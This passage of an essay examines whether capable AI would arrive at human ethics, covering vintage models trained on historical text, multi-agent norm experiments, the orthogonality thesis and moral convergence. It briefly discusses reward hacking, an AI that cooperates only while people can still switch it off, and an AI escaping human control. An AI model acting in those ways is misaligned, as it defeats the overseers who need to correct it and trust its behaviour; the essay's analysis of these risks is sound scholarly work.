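| TypewriterLM | English, 1913 | 54 billion | 7.24 billion | 7 |
| Ranke-4B | English, 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion | 4 billion | 20 |
| GPT-1900 | English, 1900 | 22 billion | 3.29 billion | 7 |
| Wieszcz-XIX | Polish, 1918 | 6.7 billion | 349 million | 19 |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese, 1840 | 1.24 billion | 983 million | 1 |

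Developers can train a model on the same text several times, as Liu did, but new text is more useful. Kocur calculates that a million words would be enough to train a model of only about a hundred thousand parameters. By that rule, the hundred million or so words that survive in ancient and medieval Greek would be enough for about ten million parameters, less than a thousandth of talkie's size.

Even talkie is weak by current standards. On difficult school science questions, most with four possible answers, it got 36% right and TypewriterLM got 28%. A modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters got 52%. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models write passages that could have appeared in a given setting between 1831 and 1930. The conversational version of talkie scored 33 out of 100, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on the modern web, scored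 71. If talkie fails to reach a moral conclusion, that may just be because it can't follow a long argument.

### The moral views of vintage models

Models take on the moral outlook of the books they learn from. *Fine-Tuned LLMs are “Time Capsules”* (2025) reports on existing models that were each given further training on novels from a single decade, from the 1950s to the 2010s. The share of leadership roles that the models gave to women rose from 8% for the 1950s to 22% for the 2010s. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements from the nineteenth-century press.

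*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig et al., September 2026) provides the fullest evidence about talkie's moral views. In the study, talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern model, completed sentences based on twelve moral questions from old opinion polls, such as whether a married woman should take a paying job if her husband can support her. The two models gave opposite answers to ten of the twelve. For instance, talkie's completions called the death penalty for murder justifiable and predicted that interracial marriages would be unsuccessful because racial differences prevent harmony.

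Ten out of twelve exaggerates the general difference between the models, because the researchers chose contested topics, some of them because public opinion had moved so much. Talkie's verdicts are also an imperfect guide to what people thought in 1930. They matched the majority view on only five of the eight questions taken from early Gallup polls, the oldest of which date from the mid-1930s. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen reports that he asked talkie a hundred times what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When he asked it to describe itself, it usually claimed to be a man, often a professional living in London. Underwood and colleagues also note that published writing mostly records the experience of elites. A model trained on it learns from many more slaveholders than slaves.

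*Time Machine Experiments* was mainly a study of living people. The researchers asked 240 adults in Britain and the United States to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. Each participant then talked with either talkie or GPT-5.5, tried to predict its moral verdicts, and repeated the ratings. Before the conversation, both groups thought people had valued goodness more a century ago than they do today. In the talkie group, the average rating for people a century ago fell from 5.49 to 4.66, which eliminated the perceived moral decline. In the GPT-5.5 group, it fell only from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today hardly changed in either group.

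This finding is about people's beliefs about the past and doesn't show that talkie rediscovered anything. Most participants said their own values had not changed. They also knew which kind of model they were talking to, so the label may have caused some of the effect. One argument that participants often made is more relevant to moral discovery. They pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. Reformers have used this argument for centuries, but Yakura and colleagues did not measure whether it changed the model's verdicts.

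### Tests of rediscovery in science and in ethics

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model can reach a moral advance that is missing from its training text, but researchers have begun to run such tests in science and technology. Levine and colleagues gave the model talkie a few examples of Python, a programming language some sixty years younger than its training text, and had it write short programs. It solved a few problems, all with a single line of code or a small change to an example. In one modest but clear success, it produced a working program to decode a cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding program to a minus sign.

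Hla trained versions of GPT-1900 to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, including the photoelectric effect and radioactive decay, according to the model card for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*. Someone who already knew which observations would overturn the old physics had to choose these puzzles, and Einstein did not have that help. Some text from after 1900 also leaked into the standard version's training data, according to the card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla built another version from earlier text alone.

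*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test. The researchers trained modern models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA with given effects. They counted a proposal as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result that scientists published after the model's training cutoff.

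They also proved that a model which makes discoveries must make mistakes too. Consider the new claims that the training text makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each has a probability between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of being true, then

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \le \frac{\text{expected discoveries}}{\text{expected errors}} \le \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

If 10% to 25% of a model's new claims are true, it will produce three to nine false claims for every true one. Chemists can test a model's proposals and discard the failures, but no comparable test exists for a new moral claim. Someone who samples a vintage model thousands of times will probably find an answer that sounds ahead of its time, but that answer will mean little unless they also report how many others were merely odd.

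The existing models' training data also ends too late for the most interesting moral cases. By 1913 every argument against slavery was in print, as were Mozi's argument for impartial concern and most of the case for votes for women, so TypewriterLM could at best repeat them. Lüshi-1840 is more promising because its training texts were written mostly without European influence, but they include Buddhist scriptures from India, and Jesuits had been publishing in Chinese since the 1580s.

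In an earlier project, *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu, Zhang and colleagues modeled moral change directly. They used text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to produce 18 models, each representing one century. They worried that AI systems might lock in the moral errors of the present, so they set tasks such as predicting how values would change next. But they made the historical models by giving modern ones further training on old books. The modern models had already been trained on text about abolition, so the historical models can't show whether anyone would have predicted it, let alone discovered it.

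### Norms in groups of agents

In another kind of experiment, researchers put many copies of a model together and observe which norms develop. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve agents play a game in which one agent could give up resources and another would receive twice as much. Donors learned how the recipient had treated others, so reputation could sustain cooperation, as repeated meetings do for tit for tat. After each round of games, the most successful half of the agents survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before choosing their own.

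Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became much more generous, groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents improved less, and groups of GPT-4o agents hardly cooperated at all. All three models were surely trained on text about reciprocity, so exposure to the norm was not enough to establish it. The Claude groups also differed widely from one run to the next, depending on how generous the first generation happened to be. Because researchers can repeat the experiment, they can observe this contingency directly, though on a small scale.

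Newer work also fails to support the idea that reasoning leads to cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a game where each agent gains by letting the others pay for a shared benefit. Agents could join a group that punished free riders or one that did not. Some ordinary models sustained high cooperation, while models that reason at length before acting, such as OpenAI's o1, cooperated much less. This fits the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. It doesn't refute the view that reason favors morality, since an agent that aims only for a high score is not reasoning about what is right.

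Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied norms with no moral content. Pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same letter as a name. Whole populations soon settled on one letter, although each agent could see only its own recent games. A small committed minority could overturn an established choice. Separate populations tended to favor the same letters without any contact, even when single agents showed no preference at the start. No letter was more correct than another, and the convergence presumably came from something in the model they all shared.

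### What a decisive experiment would need

A proper test of moral rediscovery would compare models trained separately on the writings of different traditions. Each collection of text would have to end before the traditions had much contact, which leaves less training data. When Liu stopped the Chinese collection at 1644, it shrank from 1.24 billion tokens to 773 million. The text must also not contain the moral idea being tested, and for slavery that would mean stopping before the unnamed critics whom Aristotle mentions. A more practical method would be to keep a large collection and delete every passage that questions slavery. That would be laborious, and traces would remain in laws, novels and the defences that slaveholders wrote in reply.

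The researchers would then have to check for leaks in both the text and the finished model. Since Liu's tests missed late books that were known to be there, they should also train a comparison model on text in which they had planted the idea. If their tests couldn't detect the planted passages, finding no leaks in the original model would be little evidence that it had none. Evans points out that people preserve the old texts they care about, which is a subtler leak that no filter can remove. Gregory's sermon, for example, may have survived partly because later readers admired it.

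Before seeing any answers, the researchers should publish the exact ideas they are looking for, the questions they will ask and the number of answers they will collect. Each idea should be specific enough to score, such as "nobody may own another person, whatever their origin" rather than "people deserve kindness". The questions should not suggest the answer, so it would be better to ask which laws a just ruler would change than to ask whether slavery is wrong. People should score the answers without knowing which model wrote them, rather than leaving the scoring to a modern language model, whose own values would affect the scores.

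The list should also include ideas that people later took up and then rejected, such as compulsory sterilization. Suppose it has twenty ideas that people now accept and twenty that they now reject, all equally novel for the period. If the models propose twelve of the accepted ideas and eleven of the rejected ones, they are producing novel ideas with little preference for the accepted ones. If they propose twelve and three, they are four times as likely to propose an accepted idea as a rejected one. Even then, the test measures agreement with present opinion, which may be wrong.

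Changing one thing at a time could help separate the rival explanations. If models from several traditions reached the same idea more often when they had longer to reason, that would favor truth-tracking. If they condemned slavery only after reading a description of an economy that ran well on wages, that would favor shared conditions. If models with the same training text but different random starting points reached different conclusions, contingency would be the better explanation. Diffusion would be hard to detect except by checking for leaks.

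Even traditions that never had contact share a human psychology. If models trained on their books agreed, researchers could rule out contact as the reason, but not this shared psychology.

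## Whether a capable AI would arrive at human ethics

For an AI system, rediscovering a moral idea could mean working it out, accepting it as true, or being moved to act on it. People often do one of these without another. Aristotle set out the critics' case against slavery but rejected it. Thomas Jefferson accepted that slavery was unjust but went on owning hundreds of people. Most people who oppose slavery today learned as children that it is wrong, rather than working it out themselves.

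In science, rediscovering a result mostly means working it out, whether or not it changes how the discoverer acts. People who hope that a very capable AI would come to share our ethics usually want it to act on them too. They would not be reassured by an AI that argued well against slavery and then enslaved people.

### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He imagines an AI that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Greater intelligence would make it better at counting or manufacturing, but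 wouldn't give it a reason to stop.

David Hume's view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act gives the thesis some support. Someone who believes that the building is on fire runs outside only if they also want to live. If Hume was right, a machine could accept every moral truth and do nothing about it. Bostrom adds that the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong. Some other desire might override whatever the machine's moral beliefs inclined it to do. Or the machine might plan superbly without forming those beliefs, because understanding moral truths takes some faculty that planning doesn't require. It might even be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

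Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis that excludes goals too complicated for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be stupid. He argues that anyone who rejects even this version must believe that, for some goal, no training could produce a highly capable system that pursued it, and that a rich and strongly motivated society would fail to build one even if it had a million years. This is very hard to believe when the goal is making paperclips.

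Armstrong's argument is convincing, but it establishes only that such machines are possible, not how many of the AI systems people build would share human ethics. Armstrong himself says that developers will aim at a narrow range of goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning not to expect good goals to come with intelligence.

### Whether moral belief motivates

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung examines two arguments that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have to be good. One is that moral reasoning draws on the same abilities as other reasoning. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that people learn to respond to evidence and to ethical considerations together, and he points to cognitive deficits in psychopaths. In a shorter piece with the same title, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's example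 that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazism.

The example is weaker than it looks, because many of the scientists who left Germany and Austria were Jewish and had lost their posts under Nazi law. Armstrong also lists some brilliant people who behaved very badly, including the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis.

Dung grants that a superintelligence might give the best answers to moral questions. But if its only goal is to make paperclips, it has no reason to change that goal to fit those answers, because it would then make fewer paperclips. Similarly, if you want your football team to win, that goal gives you a reason not to start supporting the other side, because your team would then be less likely to win.

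People sometimes change what they fundamentally want after thinking about ethics, so a capable AI might too. Dung answers that a machine's final goal may be more like hunger, which people don't revise. This isn't quite right, because hunger strikers let a moral aim override their hunger. His better answer is that in reinforcement learning, developers choose a reward and the system learns to earn more of it, so its goal and its abilities have different sources. Systems have become very good at earning pointless rewards, for example by moving in circles in a video game to collect points. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills whatever reward it was trained on.

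The mathematician Olle Häggström set out the other argument that Dung examines. If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence could know them, and moral internalism is true, then a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. In its strong form, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Externalists disagree and think a person can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without being any less inclined to steal.

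In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. Many internalists hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

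Even strong internalism doesn't rule out a dangerous machine, because it is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone to make paperclips. An externalist would say that it knows killing is wrong and doesn't care, while a strong internalist would say that it never really judged killing to be wrong. To rule out such a machine, Häggström's argument would need a further premise, that no system could be extremely capable without making genuine moral judgements.

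### Learning what to want

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Steve Petersen (2016) describes how an AI could come to behave well even if moral beliefs don't motivate by themselves. Programmers can't fully specify a complicated goal for a machine. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is twenty nanometres long or if nobody is left to use it. Petersen concludes that a superintelligence would have to learn what its final goal is, and that learning a goal means reasoning about it.

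Hume's view makes it hard to explain how a machine could correct its own goal. If it uses some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along, and if it uses none, the change is arbitrary. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with its other aims and its beliefs about the world, much as people work out what they want from a career. Coherence is enough to guide this reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

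Coherence alone won't make anyone good, since a tyrant could consistently seek the greatest possible suffering. Petersen therefore adds that software can split, merge and duplicate itself. A machine planning for the future would find no sharp line between a later version of itself and a separate descendant with the same purpose, so it would treat the aims of both as continuous with its own. It would also see its designers as part of this chain, ask why they had wanted paperclips, and conclude that they wanted useful ones. Since the designers' aims are connected to other people's, the machine would then look for a goal that fits everyone's. Petersen thinks this is close to ethical reasoning.

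The argument is weakest where it moves from the machine's aims to its designers' aims. A woman may understand that her parents raised her to take over the farm and still become a dentist. Their purpose explains something about her, but she doesn't have to adopt it. It is also unclear whose aims would change if the two conflicted, because, as Hopster admits, an inconsistency can be resolved in more than one way. Petersen himself gives only about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and he excludes machines with goals simple enough to specify in advance. *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* raises another possibility, that an AI with several conflicting goals might be unable to act.

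Petersen's description fits today's language models better than the paperclip maker does, because nobody writes their aims out in code. But a model acquires its aims largely while developers adjust it during training, and a system can learn a goal that way without reasoning about it.

### What the rival explanations predict

Each explanation of why human societies agree leads to a different expectation about AI.

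| Explanation | Working out the idea | Accepting it | Acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracking | Likely in any system that reasons well enough | Likely | Only if moral belief motivates the system, or it already cares about morality |
| Shared conditions | Likely where AI systems face similar problems | Likely where the norm is useful to them | Likely for as long as it is useful |
| Diffusion | Unnecessary, because the idea is in the training text | Likely, along with human mistakes | Depends on what developers reward |
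| Contingency | Possible | Possible | No reliable pattern |

If people agree because they track moral truth, a better reasoner should agree with us where we are right and disagree where we are wrong. Our generation probably makes moral mistakes, as earlier ones did, so an AI that endorsed every prevailing moral opinion of 2026 would be evidence against its tracking moral truth. Huemer thinks reformers recognize moral truths before their neighbors do because they are less biased. An AI would lack some human sources of bias, such as a slaveholder's financial interest in slavery, but it could acquire others from its training text or from the company that sells it.

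Arguments from shared conditions are harder to apply to AI, because much depends on which conditions it shares with us. For decades, philosophers have considered the simpler case of a mind that evolved elsewhere.

### Morality on Andromeda

In his 1985 essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?", the philosopher Michael Ruse asks whether a rule that seems beyond dispute to us would bind intelligent beings with a different evolutionary history. Ruse (1984) explains in *Evolution and Morality* why he thinks our ethics could have been quite different.

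Like Street, Ruse traces morality to innate tendencies that natural selection favored. People who believed that two and two make five left fewer descendants than those who got it right. People who mated with their siblings tended to have unhealthy children, so selection favored those who found incest revolting, and people came to call it wrong. Believing that morality is objective also helped our ancestors, because feeling that helping is right is simpler than calculating the return on every favor, which would be slow and need a much more powerful brain. Ruse calls objective morality a collective illusion. He argues that if we had not evolved from savannah primates, we might feel a duty to eat our children or one another's faeces, since some higher animals do such things.

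An Andromedan with that history could work out our rule against eating children, as an anthropologist works out the rules of a foreign people, but it would have no reason to accept it.

Robert Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees that our moral capacity evolved but thinks its judgements are still objective and binding on everyone. He argues that we can't coherently conceive of a fundamentally different moral system. Even if we would refuse to call a code "moral" because it required parents to eat their children, the Andromedans might still follow it, just as the paperclip machine is equally dangerous under either theory of moral judgement. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests in its abstract that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity, but nobody has a test for the Golden Rule comparable to physicists' tests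 of relativity on light from distant stars.

Ruse probably exaggerates how much a different history would change ethics. He himself says that kin selection, which favors helping relatives who carry the same genes, and reciprocal help between non-relatives occur throughout the animal kingdom. Both should then occur among social animals on other planets too, just as flight evolved separately in birds, bats and insects. Those animals would probably return favors, though they may well have strange taboos. Bostrom likewise thinks it wouldn't be very surprising if aliens cared about food, injury and their offspring, and if social ones resented free riders.

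### Copies, power and kin

Bostrom thinks an AI could be much less like us than an alien would be, because it need not have evolved. Three differences matter especially for ethics.

One difference from humans is that software can make exact copies of itself. Two identical programs in the same situation make the same move, so in the prisoner's dilemma they get either three points each for cooperating or one point each for defecting. If they take this into account they will cooperate, although some decision theorists would still recommend defecting. This cooperation doesn't require gratitude, guilt or repeated encounters. Reciprocity between different systems becomes harder, however, since a cheat could abandon one copy and carry on under another name. Death would also matter less, since, as Bostrom points out, software that can duplicate itself has little need to preserve any particular copy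 so long as its goals survive.

An AI might still come to value keeping promises, but for a different reason. Bostrom suggests that an agent able to show others its goals could adopt keeping its word as a final goal, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. This would be a good example of humans and AIs developing the same norm because both need others to trust them.

Unequal power is more worrying. If AI systems became much stronger than people, we would be like Hume's creatures, too weak for reciprocity to protect us. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled at cooperation would stop cooperating once that no longer served its purpose. Good behavior by a system that people can still switch off is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave once they can't. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider whether an intelligent AI might treat people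 well because doing so benefits the AI, because it keeps a benevolent disposition, or because it values human welfare for its own sake. They judge these reasons insufficient or unlikely to apply unless developers deliberately prepare for them.

AI systems also have no kin. IEET's *Would AI and Aliens be Moral in a Godless Universe?* describes the philosopher Erik Wielenberg's view that our moral perception depends on our long childhood. Human children need years of care from parents and other adults, and this shapes how people see one another. He thinks that if children were born knowing how to survive, we might never have discovered some moral truths. A copied AI starts in that condition, because it has everything the original knew.

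Having no family might also make impartial concern easier for an AI. People find it difficult largely because they love their own children more than strangers. But an AI without favorites wouldn't necessarily care about everyone, because it could also be impartial by caring about nobody.

### Inheritance and accident

Diffusion is the most likely way for AI systems to acquire human ethics in the near future, because developers train them on human writing. They will also learn the errors in that writing. Just as talkie learned much of the morality of its period, a model trained today presumably learns mistakes that we can't yet identify.

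Yet that writing also contains the methods people have used to find such mistakes. If Sauer is right that moral progress mostly means applying old values to people who had been left out, a model could do the same with the values it inherited, drawing new conclusions from existing premises as most reformers have. This seems more realistic than a machine discovering ethics from nothing.

If our present morality is the result of historical accidents, we can't expect AI systems to arrive at it independently. Small differences in training could lead them to different values, as different starting generations led the cooperating Claude agents to different outcomes. Copying would make such accidents matter more, because a company could run millions of copies of one system with whatever values it happened to acquire. Outsiders might then mistake agreement among the copies for convergence.

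### Convergence after long reflection

AI might also change what people believe by helping them think about ethics for much longer than anyone can now. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought. They ask whether most people with power would come to agree on an accurate view of what makes the future good, and would want to bring about such a future. This requires people to want to do what is best even if it differs from the causes they now support.

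They think such agreement is unlikely. Present agreement is weak evidence for it, because health, wealth and freedom are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who values pleasure and someone who values the satisfaction of desires can both support curing a disease. With very advanced technology, the first might want to create minds in a uniform state of bliss, which the second might consider nearly worthless. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and more of it could widen small differences between their views, just as two walkers who set off in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

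MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that, if moral realism is true, people will agree more easily in their moral beliefs than in their actions. The correct ethics would probably seem alien to most people. On an externalist view, they could learn it and remain unmoved, like people who believe they ought to give more to charity and don't. On an internalist view, learning it would change what they wanted, so they might prefer not to find out.

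If antirealism is true, there is no shared moral truth for people to converge on. Each person might then define what is right as whatever they would approve of after ideal reflection, but people would choose different ways of reflecting. MacAskill and Moorhouse also point to what they call free parameters, details that reasoning leaves open. Two people who agreed that only happiness matters would still have to decide which of countless possible experiences is the happiest and what kind of brain or computer produces it most efficiently, and they could reach different answers.

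The argument from free parameters is good, but it concerns a much more demanding agreement than the one that ended legal slavery. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that nearly all the value of the future depends on getting the details right. Two people can disagree about the best possible experience and still agree that nobody may own another person. Their comparison to walkers also depends on the ground being flat. If some arguments tend to persuade people from any starting point, the ground slopes, and walkers who begin far apart could end in the same valley. The claim that true ethics would seem alien is partly a guess. Abolition would have seemed alien to most Romans, but their descendants came to accept it.

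MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in compromise. In a summary of their essay, MacAskill imagines environmentalists keeping the Earth while utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, settle distant galaxies. He estimates that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5% to 10% of what it could be. This figure is his judgement of how good the future will be, not of how likely people are to converge.

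### The convergent morality thesis

According to the convergent morality thesis, if we and a substantial share of other possible minds reflected well enough, we would all reach roughly the same moral view. An antirealist can accept this as a prediction about how minds develop, because it doesn't require moral facts. Defenders of the thesis argue that people who reflect on ethics often reach conclusions that would have persuaded their earlier selves, which we wouldn't expect if values were arbitrary.

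Part of morality may be easier to derive than the rest. A society that cares only about making paperclips and one that cares only about making staples would probably both forbid theft, since production suffers when people steal. But reflecting on theft would never lead the first society to prefer staples. Different minds might converge on concern for other people's happiness if it resembles the ban on theft, but not if it resembles the preference for staples.

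*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* considers what the thesis would mean for developers. They might give an AI skill at moral reflection and a reasonable starting point, such as examples of what people value, much as parents do with children. If the AI escaped human control, it might still work out the right thing to do. The essay presents this mainly as a backup, because nobody knows how to ensure that such reflection would keep working in a superintelligence. An AI with its own moral motives might also disobey its users, which would be good if they were planning a murder but dangerous if the AI were mistaken.

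The thesis is hard to test, partly because "possible minds" is a vague category. Developers build a few kinds of mind, from human text and for human customers, rather than choosing at random from all possible ones. A real AI might therefore differ from most possible minds in whether it shares our view.

### Proofs and moral arguments

Mathematics shows what an AI system can contribute when others can check its work. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). It was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification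 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). People could therefore accept the proof without trusting Claude's judgement or knowing whether it cared about prime numbers.

A philosopher could write a moral argument in Lean too. Lean would check that the conclusion followed from the premises, but it would also accept a valid argument from the premise that only one's own tribe matters. Mathematicians also start from unproved axioms, but most use the same ones, and someone who doubts an axiom can still agree about what follows from it. Moral disputes are often about the premises themselves. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Ruse and Wilson complain that philosophers typically treat those premises like mathematical propositions, as eternal truths independent of human evolution.

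If an AI announced a surprising moral conclusion, we would find it hard to tell whether it was an insight or a mistake. Suppose it argued that keeping pets is as wrong as keeping slaves. People could check its factual claims about animals, see whether separately trained systems agreed, and test the argument against objections. None of this would settle the matter the way Lean can settle whether a mathematical proof is valid. Persuasiveness would be an especially poor test, because a system that reasons better than we do could probably also make a false conclusion sound convincing.

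One response is to avoid giving an AI any final account of what is good. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes that the AI should instead aim to preserve the people and institutions that moral philosophy needs to keep developing, and to guarantee a minimum of welfare for every being that already matters morally. Developers would still have to decide which beings those are, and they would have no proof checker for that decision either.
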